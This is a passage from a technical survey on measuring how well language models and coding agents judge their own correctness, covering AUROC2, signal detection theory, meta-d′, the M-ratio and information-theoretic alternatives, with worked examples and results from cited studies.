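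The prompt did work as intended in some cases. For example, one patch that was supposed to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer had followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and given it 25%.

Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison for a different intervention and got a clearer result. They showed models a record of their own past attempts at similar problems, including which ones had turned out right, and asked them to restate their confidence. Across four models and six question sets, confidence fell by an average of 18 points for wrong answers and 6 points for right ones, and it fell more for wrong answers in all 24 combinations of model and question set. When the models were asked again without the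 record, the average area under the curve stayed level for one model and fell for the other three. So the useful information came from the record, which contains verdicts from outside the model, not from the request to think again.

### The same model but a different agent

The copy that reviews a patch in this study has the same *base model* (the same trained network) as the coding agent, but it has no memory of what the agent tried, which tests it skipped or where it guessed. Kaddour and colleagues explicitly define their quantity as the probability that an agent built on the same model succeeds, although they abbreviate it as "probability that I succeed".

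The word "self" therefore applies only loosely here. For an instance whose job is to review a patch, "this patch works" is a type-1 answer, and the areas measured after the run describe how well a model reviews code written by another instance of the same model. They show whether the model's general knowledge is enough to recognise its typical mistakes, not whether the agent that did the work had noticed something wrong.

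Models get similar results when they judge other models' work. King and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and a Qwen model directly about finished runs by other models, and the areas ranged from 0.50 to 0.66 on three sets of difficult tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ from Kaddour and colleagues', but it suggests that the low areas in both studies may have more to do with how hard it is to judge finished work by reading it than with self-knowledge.

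The agent that did the work could judge it better than a fresh reader, because it has seen more, or worse, because it is committed to its choices. Zhang and colleagues compared the confidence that an agent stated at the end of its run with the verdict of a fresh call to the same model, which reread the whole run. Across four models and three sets of tasks, the fresh call had the larger area under the curve in eight of the twelve comparisons, the original agent had it in three, and they tied in one. Many of the gaps were small, and their direction varied between models. On tasks in simulated everyday apps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at the end of its own run (0.70 against 0.63), while Qwen3.5 did better on a fresh reading (0.67 against 0.58). The choice of reporter can affect the score, so a study needs to state which one it used.

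Reviewers also do not reliably give higher ratings to patches from their own base model. In a small check on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each judge both models' patches. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The reviewers were overconfident about both models' patches.

### Sensitivity rises with skill

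AUROC2 removes the effect of overall optimism, but it still depends on how the agent does the underlying task, including which answer it favours when there are two. Suppose an agent reads code changes, half of which contain a bug, and its evidence differs by one standard deviation on average between changes with and without a bug. If it always picks the likelier answer, it gets 69% right, and ideal confidence ratings would give an AUROC2 of about 0.66. If it says "no bug" almost every time, it gets only about half right, but the ideal AUROC2 rises to about 0.76. The agent has the same evidence in both cases, but in the second it hardly uses that evidence to choose an answer, so nearly all of it is left to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Barrett and colleagues take this dependence, which affects even an ideal judge, as a reason to doubt the usefulness of type-2 ROC curves.

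Skill has a more direct effect. In the earlier bug-spotting example, the area for an ideal judge of its own answers rose from about 0.58 at 60% correct to about 0.86 at 90%. A ranking by AUROC2 would put the more skilled of two such agents far ahead, although both make full use of their evidence. Servajean and Servajean conclude that judging whether an agent's sensitivity is good or poor requires taking its type-1 performance into account.

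Real comparisons can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compared five GPT models on 108 diagnostic questions. GPT-5 had the largest area, at 0.92, but that figure alone cannot separate better self-assessment from more accurate diagnosis. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a smaller area (0.79 against 0.87). Greater accuracy would normally raise the area, so this looks like a real weakness in GPT-4.1 mini's confidence ratings, unless it is chance. AUROC2 could not be computed for one model because it answered every question correctly, leaving no errors to compare with its successes.

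Psychologists sometimes avoid the problem by adjusting the difficulty until everyone has the same success rate, then comparing the areas under their curves. An evaluator could do this with agents by giving the stronger one harder tasks, but the agents would then be assessing themselves on different tasks.

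## Efficiency: meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Another way to compare agents of unequal skill is to leave the tasks as they are and calculate how well an ideal judge with each agent's skill could tell that agent's right answers from its wrong ones. An agent's efficiency is how close it comes to that benchmark. For tasks with two possible answers, the benchmark comes from *signal detection theory*, a statistical model of decisions based on noisy evidence.

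### Evidence, d′ and the criterion

Suppose again that an agent reads code changes, half of which contain a bug, and answers "bug" or "no bug". The theory assumes that each change gives the agent a single number x, the strength of its evidence for a bug. x follows a normal distribution with a mean of +d′/2 for changes with a bug and −d′/2 for changes without one. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The agent answers "bug" whenever x is above a cutoff c, called the *criterion*.

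Nobody observes x directly, but the agent's answers reveal both d′ and c. The type-1 hit rate is the share of buggy changes that the agent calls buggy, and the type-1 false-alarm rate is the share of clean changes that it calls buggy. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

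c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

An agent with a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31% has a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0. A more cautious agent might report bugs in only 31% of the buggy changes and 7% of the clean ones. Its d′ is also about 1, but its criterion is 1, and it gets 62% of its answers right, compared with 69% for the first agent. The two agents have equally good evidence, but the cautious one needs stronger evidence before it reports a bug.

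A prompt can move the criterion. In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean warned language models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. When GPT-5 judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing, its criterion was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and +1.00 with a warning about the other. According to the theory, d′ should stay the same when only the criterion moves. It mostly did, but it changed clearly in 4 of 27 comparisons across models and tasks, once by 41%.

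### Confidence as distance from the criterion

In the standard model, x also determines confidence: the further x lies from the criterion, the surer the agent is. Take an unbiased agent (c = 0) that reports high confidence when x is more than k away from zero in either direction. On a buggy change, it is right if x is above 0, which has probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a. It is right and confident if x is above k, which has probability Φ(d′/2 − k). It is wrong if x is below 0, and wrong and confident if x is below −k. Clean changes give the same results by symmetry, so:

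type-2 hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − k) / Φ(d′/2)

type-2 false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − k) / Φ(−d′/2)

Barrett and colleagues give the general formulas for agents that favour one answer. With k = 1, the unbiased case gives:

| | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69% | 84% |
| Type-2 hit rate | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Type-2 false-alarm rate | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| AUROC2 with finely graded confidence | 0.66 | 0.80 |

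Both columns describe an ideal observer with the same confidence threshold, so the type-2 rates are better in the second column only because the bugs are easier to spot.

### Running the model backwards

*A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2012) proposed reversing this calculation. The method starts from the observed confidence ratings and finds the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. This value, called *meta-d′*, is in the same units as d′, so a researcher can divide it by d′ to get the *M-ratio*, meta-d′ / d′.

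For example, suppose an unbiased agent gets 84% of its answers right, so its d′ is 2. It reports high confidence on 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. The table shows that an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce those rates, so the agent's meta-d′ is 1 and its M-ratio is 0.5. Its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with half its d′.

The method also accounts for how much the agent favours one answer, by giving the ideal observer the same ratio of criterion to d′ as the agent. This removes a problem with AUROC2, where an ideal judge with a d′ of 1 could score either 0.66 or 0.76 depending on how often it answered "no bug", although its M-ratio is 1 in both cases.

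With only two levels of confidence and an unbiased agent, the two type-2 rates give two equations in two unknowns, meta-d′ and k, so the solution is exact. With a five-point scale, the researcher counts how often the agent gave each rating for each combination of truth and answer, which yields 16 independent proportions. The model has only nine unknowns (meta-d′ and four confidence cutoffs for each of the two answers), so it generally can't match all 16 proportions exactly. The researcher instead uses *maximum likelihood* estimation to find the values that make the observed counts most probable.

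The fit assumes that confidence is equally informative for both answers, but an agent's confidence might be a good guide when it says "bug" and a poor one when it says "no bug". *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, a later chapter by Maniscalco and Lau, describes a version that fits a separate meta-d′ to each answer. Barrett and colleagues found such separate estimates less stable than a combined one.

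Maximum likelihood also works poorly when some counts are zero, for instance when an agent never makes an error with high confidence. Researchers often add a small constant to every count, which can distort the estimate when there are few answers. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) offers a *hierarchical Bayesian* alternative that estimates the M-ratios of a group of observers together. Each observer's estimate moves towards the group average, and moves further when that observer's data are sparse. The method uses the logarithm of the M-ratio, so a doubling and a halving count as equally large changes.

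A Bayesian fit also needs a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible. Fleming's default prior roughly follows 167 estimates from studies of human perception. The prior hardly matters with thousands of answers, but with a few dozen it could pull a language model's estimate toward human values. A researcher may want to widen the prior in that case.

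### Three language models on two-way tasks

In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues used meta-d′ to help a system choose which of several AI models to trust on a task, and the combination was more accurate than the individual models. Servajean and Servajean used meta-d′ to evaluate GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks: deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, whether it comes from speech or writing, and whether someone has removed a "the" from it. They gave the model each sentence in a new conversation, and it gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

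Each model judged 20,000 sentences on the first task and 10,000 on each of the others. The first task needed more because the models were right roughly 95% of the time, and the fit requires enough errors to compare with the right answers.

| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
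| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so by this measure no model used all its evidence when it rated its confidence. GPT-5's M-ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 across the tasks while its AUROC2 ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, so its efficiency varied less than AUROC2 alone might suggest. DeepSeek's AUROC2 varied even more, from 0.57 to 0.80, but its M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks. Mistral's M-ratio fell from 0.90 on the first task to 0.69 on the last, so an efficiency score from one task may not apply to another.

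Across the nine cases, the rank correlation with d′ was 0.9 for AUROC2 and 0.45 for the M-ratio. With so few cases, the 0.45 could easily be chance.

AUROC2 and the M-ratio give opposite rankings in one comparison. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77), and both differences are statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to show how AUROC2 can mislead. DeepSeek's confidence separated right from wrong answers better in absolute terms, but DeepSeek had much better evidence and used a smaller share of it.

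However, the difference in d′ probably doesn't explain the whole gap in AUROC2. If both models had used finely graded confidence and favoured neither answer, their meta-d′ values would imply areas of about 0.83 and 0.77, a gap of 0.06 instead of 0.14. Much of the rest probably comes from tied confidence ratings. The models used the full confidence scale only on the first task, and on the others Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings. Ties lower AUROC2, whereas meta-d′ fills in the missing parts of the curve by assuming that the evidence follows two normal distributions. This is an advantage if the assumption holds, but otherwise a source of error.

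These experiments also differ from real agent work. The models classified single sentences without tools, and GPT-5 reasoned before answering while DeepSeek did not. The results show that the method can work on language models, but they are not a good basis for estimating how efficiently a coding agent judges its own work.

### Ratios above and below 1

The M-ratio can exceed 1 if the agent learns something between answering and rating its confidence, for instance by running the code. In simulations by Barrett and colleagues, meta-d′ was higher than d′ when the observers' evidence improved after they answered, and lower when it faded. Fleming simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added random noise to its evidence only when it rated its confidence. Its M-ratio was about 0.64.

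In the first bug-spotting example, Agent A stated 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. With a cutoff between those two values, its type-2 hit rate is 1 and its type-2 false-alarm rate is 0. No finite d′ would let an ideal observer do that, so Agent A's meta-d′ is not finite either. Meta-d′ can also be unreliable for less extreme agents. Barrett and colleagues recommend using it only when the rates used in the calculation lie between 0.05 and 0.95, because outside that range a small change in the data can change the result a lot.

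Liu and colleagues give the usual interpretation, in which a ratio below 1 means that information was lost before the confidence rating and a ratio above 1 means that the rating drew on extra information. Rahnev, in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, advises against assuming either explanation automatically, partly because mixing easy and hard tasks can raise the ratio.

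Suppose half the code changes are hard for an agent (d′ = 0.5, 60% right) and half are easy (d′ = 4, 98% right). The agent is an ideal observer, so its M-ratio is 1 on either half. Pooling the two halves gives 79% right answers and a d′ of 1.6. With a confidence threshold of k = 1, the agent is confident on 68% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. This corresponds to a meta-d′ of about 1.83 and an M-ratio of 1.15. The agent learned nothing after answering. Its M-ratio exceeds 1 because its confidence reflects which changes were easy, and the pooled d′ understates how good its evidence was on those changes.

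Ratios below 1 are ambiguous too. An agent may have lost evidence by the time it rates its confidence, or it may use its confidence scale inconsistently, giving the same evidence a 4 one time and a 3 the next. Fleming and Lau point out that both problems lower the M-ratio and that meta-d′ cannot distinguish them. The remedies could differ, since clearer definitions of the ratings might help an inconsistent agent but would not restore lost evidence.

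### Testing whether skill and bias are gone

Maniscalco and Lau designed meta-d′ so that neither skill nor a preference for one answer would distort the comparison with d′. This works perfectly if the standard model is true. Barrett and colleagues tested meta-d′ under other models, including some where the evidence improved or faded and one where the criterion varied from trial to trial. Meta-d′ changed little as they moved the criterion and the confidence thresholds, although it varied more when the two evidence distributions had unequal widths.

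Unequal widths may be common in bug-spotting. Barrett and colleagues note that equal widths are a safer assumption when an observer distinguishes A from B than when it judges whether something is present. An evaluator could avoid part of the problem by showing the agent two versions of a change and asking which has the bug.

Simulations like these depend on the models researchers choose. Rahnev instead tested 17 measures on real data from six experiments in which people made two-way judgments about images, such as which of two squares contained more dots. To check whether the measures were valid, Rahnev made confidence less informative by lowering it one point on some right answers and raising it one point on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. In one experiment, altering 2% of the trials lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72.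 Relative to each measure's ordinary fluctuations, the drops were similar in size for 16 of the 17.

The measures differed much more in how strongly they depended on task difficulty and overall confidence. Rahnev compared scores on easy and hard versions of the same task, and recoded the ratings to make people look more or less confident overall. The first two columns below give the resulting changes, measured in standard deviations, where zero is ideal. The last column gives reliability between days, based on 400 trials a day, where 1 is ideal.

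| | Easier task | Higher confidence | Reliability between days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | +2.29 | +0.51 | 0.73 |
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 | 0.42 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | +0.43 | 0.47 |

The M-ratio removes most of the effect of skill but slightly overcorrects, so people appear a little less efficient on easier tasks. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, instead of dividing by it, overcorrects more. The M-ratio also rises somewhat when people use higher confidence ratings, although this effect was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments Rahnev used to test it. None of the measures depended strongly on a preference for one answer, but that result comes from only ten people.

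The M-ratio still depends on skill and bias, but much less than AUROC2 does. Because it overcorrects for skill, it tends to favor the less skilled of two models. A small advantage for the less skilled model might therefore be an artifact, but overcorrection can't explain a higher M-ratio for the more skilled one.

### Low reliability and unstable ratios

The M-ratio's worst result is its reliability of 0.42, which means that less than half of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting differences between them. With 100 trials a day, its reliability was only 0.23. AUROC2's reliability was much higher, at 0.73, but Rahnev warns that this may come partly or entirely from differences in skill, since d′, which measures skill, had a reliability of 0.84.

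It isn't clear how far this applies to AI. A fixed model doesn't have good and bad days as people do, and models may differ in efficiency more than people do. But a model's scores can change with the prompt and the choice of tasks. A ranking of models by M-ratio would be more convincing if it held up on a second set of tasks with a differently worded prompt.

Dividing by d′ also makes the ratio unstable when d′ is small. An unbiased agent that gets 54% of its answers right has a d′ of about 0.2. With 400 answers, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.125. Even if we knew that meta-d′ was exactly 0.15, the M-ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2 within one standard error of d′. If d′ were 2 and meta-d′ were 1.5, the range would be only 0.70 to 0.81. Rahnev therefore recommends tasks with a d′ above 1, which means more than about 69% correct for an unbiased agent.

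Current agents can fall outside this range on either side. The code reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* accepted correct implementations at most 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A reviewer that accepts 58% of correct implementations and 43% of wrong ones has a d′ of only 0.38, so its M-ratio would mean little. At the other extreme, Rahnev excluded people who were right more than 95% of the time, or who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable. The models in Servajean and Servajean's first task were close to the accuracy limit, and a model that nearly always says it is certain would exceed the limit on repeated ratings.

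Hierarchical fits reduce the noise but can introduce a different error. If a researcher fits two groups separately, the method pulls each observer's estimate towards its own group's average, which can exaggerate the difference between the groups. In simulations that resampled human data so that no true difference existed, separate fits produced false positives slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time. The rate returned to about 5% when the prior applied to the difference between the groups. The same precaution makes sense when comparing two families of AI models.

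An ordinary t-test on raw M-ratios errs in the other direction, missing real differences because a few extreme ratios inflate the spread. Taking logarithms of the ratios first largely fixes this.

### Why it is still the default

Rahnev nevertheless recommends the M-ratio as the default measure. Most of the alternatives were clearly worse on at least one test, and there was no strong reason to switch to the few that did about as well. The most promising alternative is *meta-noise*, which estimates directly how much random noise enters a person's confidence ratings. It comes from an explicit model of how people form confidence, so its assumptions are easier to examine, and it can combine tasks of different difficulty in a principled way. However, the amount of noise can't be negative, so meta-noise can't represent an agent that learns something after answering, as some agents can by running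 their code.

Rahnev also advises researchers to calculate several measures, especially when skill or overall confidence might explain a result. This is sensible only if they report all of them. In the same resampled human data, researchers who tried two measures and reported whichever showed a difference would have found a false difference about 8% of the time, or about 17% of the time with nine measures. Choosing the main measure before collecting the data avoids this problem.

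A reasonable way to test an agent that reviews code is to give it changes of similar difficulty, half of them faulty, that it judges correctly perhaps 70 to 90% of the time. Rahnev's minimum is 100 trials per person, or 400 for studies that compare individuals, and 400 is the better guide for ranking agents. Reporting d′, the criterion and AUROC2 alongside the M-ratio lets readers see whether a difference in efficiency comes from the confidence ratings or from the answers.

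In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen plan to run Rahnev's tests on newer measures that don't assume normal distributions and apply to more kinds of task. Agents need such measures because M-ratio is undefined for tasks like writing a patch. The agent isn't choosing between two answers, so it has no type-1 hit rate or false-alarm rate. Cacioli found the same problem with open-ended questions.

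## Measuring efficiency when the task has no two-way choice

The first version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported M-ratios for language models answering open trivia questions. Cacioli later withdrew these ratios because the questions did not offer the two alternatives that the calculation needs.

### Why an open task has no d′

The hit and false-alarm rates used to calculate d′ require two kinds of case, such as code with a bug and code without one, and two possible answers. The researcher must also know, before the agent answers, which kind of case it is looking at.

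Bug-fixing meets none of these conditions. Every task contains a bug, the agent always produces a patch, and that patch alone determines whether the run is a success or a failure. There is therefore no d′ to divide by, and meta-d′ is meaningless too, because it describes an ideal observer who makes a two-way choice.

The success rate can't substitute for d′, because how good a given rate is depends on how often guessing would succeed. The agent in the earlier 100-run table succeeded on 40% of its runs. On a balanced two-way task, that would be worse than guessing and would give an unbiased agent a d′ of about −0.5. For bug-fixing, it may be excellent, since random changes to the code would almost never work.

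Two-way tasks also limit self-assessment in a way that open tasks do not. If an agent knows that its answer to a two-way question is wrong, it knows the right answer and can switch. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its model, where a classifier with 40% confidence in one answer gives the other answer with 60% confidence instead. In an open task such as bug fixing, an agent can know that its patch fails without knowing how to write one that works. Its skill at fixing bugs therefore sets no obvious ceiling on how well it could judge its patches, and efficiency is sensitivity measured against such a ceiling.

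### When correctness stands in for the alternatives

A researcher can still force open answers into the two-way model. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) treated correct answers as the signal and incorrect answers as noise, and used the average log-probability the LLM gave to the words of its answer as the evidence. To get an M-ratio, the researcher also has to pick a confidence threshold and treat every answer above it as if the LLM had responded "correct".

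In the 100-run table, the agent gave a medium or high rating to 90% of its successes and 70% of its failures, so the stand-in for d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.7), or 0.76. The split between medium and high ratings gives a meta-d′ of about 0.78, so the M-ratio is 1.03. The ratings predicted success only weakly, with an AUROC2 of 0.675, even though that M-ratio would normally mean that the agent used all its evidence.

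The M-ratio is near 1 here because d′ and meta-d′ both measure how far apart successes and failures lie on the confidence scale, using the same table of confidence against correctness. If confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures, this distance is the same at every cutoff. The M-ratio is then exactly 1, whether the agent's confidence predicts success very well or barely better than chance.

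It moves away from 1 when the curves have different widths. To check for this, a researcher can apply the z function to the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at each cutoff and plot the first against the second. If both curves are normal, the points of this *z-ROC* lie on a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of confidence on wrong answers divided by that on right answers, so a slope of 1 means equal widths. The slope for the 100-run table is 0.98.

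In Cacioli's data, the slope for Mistral-7B, a small open model, was 0.78, and the line crossed the vertical axis at about 1.0. The apparent d′ would be 1.23 at a cutoff that 16% of wrong answers pass, and 0.79 at a cutoff that 84% of them pass. A ratio of two such figures can be far from 1, but it doesn't measure how much of its evidence the model used.

Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the models' z-ROC slopes and the M-ratios that this method produced. The correlation would be weak evidence by itself because the study covered only four models, but the algebra predicts it. When Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure that needs no two-way choice, the difference in efficiency between the models reversed.

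Cacioli recommends reporting the slope anyway, as a real property of each model. But the slope can depend heavily on how it is calculated. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* gives a slope of 0.78 from twenty bins of equal width, and a ratio of 1.17 from a direct fit of the two curves. The later paper found a slope of 1.18 for the same model and questions, using eight equally full bins. These figures lead to different conclusions about whether confidence varies more for right answers or wrong ones.

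Servajean and Servajean are more willing to use meta-d′ on open questions. They write that researchers can do so by relabelling the answers as correct or incorrect, but warn that some of the method's assumptions may then fail. Using meta-d′ this way is reasonable for measuring sensitivity, since it still expresses how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The same defence does not work for the M-ratio, which is 1 for every agent if the assumptions hold perfectly and otherwise reflects the shape of the curves.

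### What other studies used as the type-1 decision

An M-ratio for a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how its d′ was obtained. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, the model chose between two labels for a sentence and then rated its confidence, so the d′ came from a genuine two-way choice.

Dai and Wang, whose paper first appeared as *Rescaling confidence*, used multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. To calculate d′, they compared the share of right answers that had confidence above the model's own cutoff with the same share of wrong answers. For meta-d′, they made the same comparison at cutoffs of 90% and 95% of the scale. Both quantities therefore describe how confidence relates to correctness, as in Cacioli's withdrawn analysis.

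On the standard 0–100 scale, the six models' M-ratios ranged from 0.62 for the smaller Qwen3 model to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives a d′ between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. Because d′ is nearly constant, the M-ratios mostly repeat the differences in meta-d′ and are poor evidence that GPT-5.2 judges itself more efficiently than the others.

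Dai and Wang's main result, which concerns the confidence scale, is less vulnerable to the objection. All seven models in this comparison had a higher M-ratio with a 0–20 scale than with a 0–100 scale, by 0.03 to 0.08. Each model is compared with itself, and its accuracy is stable, so the result does not depend on correcting for skill. Meta-d′ alone was also higher for every model with the 0–20 scale.

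However, the fixed cutoffs could explain some of the improvement. Only 10 is above 90% of a 0–10 scale, but both 19 and 20 are above 90% of a 0–20 scale. Models give a few round numbers more often than others, so changing the scale also changes which of their common answers count as confident. Comparing the areas under the full curves would avoid this problem.

Another approach is to measure skill in a separate test. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli also turned 2,000 of the trivia questions into four-option questions and converted the share of correct choices into a d′. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B chose correctly 97.5% of the time, but in the later paper it was right only 58% of the time when it had to produce the answer itself. Recognising an answer is a different skill from producing one, as with picking the working patch out of four rather than writing it. A d′ from the easier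 test would therefore be the wrong measure of skill to use when assessing confidence on the harder one.

### Normalised metacognitive information

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed a measure that needs no d′. It asks how much an observer's confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether the observer is right. The uncertainty about an event with probability p, called its *entropy*, is measured in bits:

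H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. *Metacognitive information* is the entropy of success before we see the agent's confidence, minus the average entropy that remains afterwards. Dividing it by the starting entropy gives *normalised metacognitive information*, the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes. Cacioli adopted the normalised measure instead of the M-ratio.

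In the 100-run table, 40% of runs succeed, so the starting entropy is 0.971 bits. The remaining entropy is 0.985 bits for runs with high confidence, 0.918 for medium and 0.684 for low. Weighted by the number of runs at each level, the average is 0.895. The ratings therefore provide 0.971 − 0.895 = 0.076 bits, or 0.078 of the starting entropy.

A high confidence rating raises the estimated chance of success from 40% to 57%, which slightly increases uncertainty because 57% is closer to 50%. Most of the information comes from the low ratings, which mark runs that usually fail.

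Part of the 0.076 bits is due to chance. Even if confidence were unrelated to success, the success rates at the three levels would differ a little in any sample, and the formula counts every difference as information. Cacioli estimates this bias by shuffling the confidence ratings among the answers 2,000 times and averaging the information that remains. For our table, the bias is about 0.014 bits, which leaves 0.062 bits, or about 0.063 of the total.

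The bias grows with the number of confidence levels. With eight levels and 100 runs, it would be about 0.05 bits, nearly as much information as the ratings in our table appeared to provide. With Cacioli's 5,000 questions, it is about 0.001 bits.

Extra levels can also add real information. Merging medium and low in our table lowers the uncorrected score from 0.078 to 0.066. Dayan considers this a strength, since an observer who can distinguish an 80–85% chance of being right from an 85–90% chance knows more than one who can't. But it means agents can be compared fairly only if they use the same scale.

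The measure also ignores the direction of the ratings. An agent that reports 0% confidence on every success and 100% on every failure gets a perfect score of 1, because anyone who knows to reverse its ratings can identify every outcome. Its AUROC2 is 0, so reporting both scores would expose the reversal.

### Why this is not efficiency in the earlier sense

Normalised metacognitive information compares an agent with a judge who removes all uncertainty about success, rather than with an ideal observer who has the agent's own skill. On two-way tasks, where both standards exist, they differ widely. Meyen and colleagues describe three classifiers that are each right 70% of the time. Without confidence ratings, each classifier's answer provides 0.12 bits about the true label. The ratings add nothing if every answer has the same confidence. They raise the total to 0.18 bits if the evidence follows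 the standard model, and to 0.40 bits if the classifier is always either certain or guessing.

For a given accuracy, the maximum occurs when the observer is always either certain or guessing. The table shows the resulting normalised scores for perfectly calibrated observers who always choose the likelier of two equally common answers.

| Correct answers | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer in the standard model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
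| Maximum for any kind of evidence | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In the standard model, a score of 0.06 is therefore ideal at 70% correct but poor at 90%. Ranking agents by this measure can still favor agents that are better at the task, as ranking by AUROC2 can. We have no such table for bug-fixing, so we can't tell whether 0.063 is a good score for an agent that fixes 40% of bugs.

Dayan also proposed dividing by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. This is much closer to the M-ratio, but it requires a d′ again. Meyen and colleagues' own solution, *relative metainformation*, places an observer's information on a scale from the minimum to the maximum possible for its accuracy. At 70% correct, the standard ideal observer, whose M-ratio is 1, scores only about 0.2 on this scale. Meyen and colleagues extend their approach to any finite number of labels, but patches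 have no fixed list of labels.

Some of the evidence that the measure works also comes from two-way tasks. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, which Cacioli cites as validation, defines the measure for an observer choosing between two answers and tests it on face matching.

Cacioli's results on open questions are encouraging for the practical use of the normalised score. After Cacioli corrected a faulty answer scorer, the scores on one set of trivia questions ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 17 points for Gemma and 26 points for Llama, and across the four models a higher score always went with a larger gain. Of the six subject areas, every model had its lowest normalised score in science and technology, so an overall score can hide a weak area.

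But AUROC2 ranked the four models in the same order as the new measure on both sets of questions, so the new measure added nothing to the ranking. These results also concern the models' internal probabilities, and a model's stated confidence might carry more or less information.

### The ratio of observed to expected AUROC2

Rahnev tested another correction for skill, which divides an agent's AUROC2 by the AUROC2 that signal detection theory predicts for it. The prediction uses the agent's d′ and its cutoffs for choosing an answer and for each level of confidence. An agent that uses only two confidence ratings therefore has a lower predicted AUROC2, which compensates for its tied ratings.

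The earlier agent with a d′ of 2 was highly confident on 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. Its AUROC2 is 0.61 and the expected value is 0.72, so the ratio is 0.85, while its M-ratio was 0.5. The two ratios differ so much because an uninformative AUROC2 is 0.5 instead of 0. If the agent had been equally confident on right and wrong answers, its AUROC2 ratio would still be about 0.7.

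The ratio stays stable when d′ is small because the expected area is never close to zero. In Rahnev's tests, it depended less on overall confidence than the M-ratio did (an effect of 0.09 standard deviations versus 0.27), but more on task difficulty (−0.39 versus −0.18). Its reliability between days was slightly lower, at 0.36 versus 0.42.

The prediction assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, and it still requires a d′ from a two-way choice. An agent that writes patches makes no such choice, so a researcher can calculate the observed area but not the expected one.

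### Restoring a two-way choice

A researcher who wants a genuine M-ratio can change the agent's task from fixing bugs to judging finished runs, half of them successful. The agent gives each run a verdict of pass or fail, then rates its confidence in that verdict. This extends Servajean and Servajean's design from sentences to agent runs, and their results do not show how well it would work there.

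The agent's pass-or-fail verdict is now the type-1 judgment. The hit rate is the share of successful runs that the agent marks "pass", and the false-alarm rate is the share of failed runs that it marks "pass". The type-2 judgment is the agent's confidence that its verdict is right, so a confident "fail" on a broken patch counts as confident and correct.

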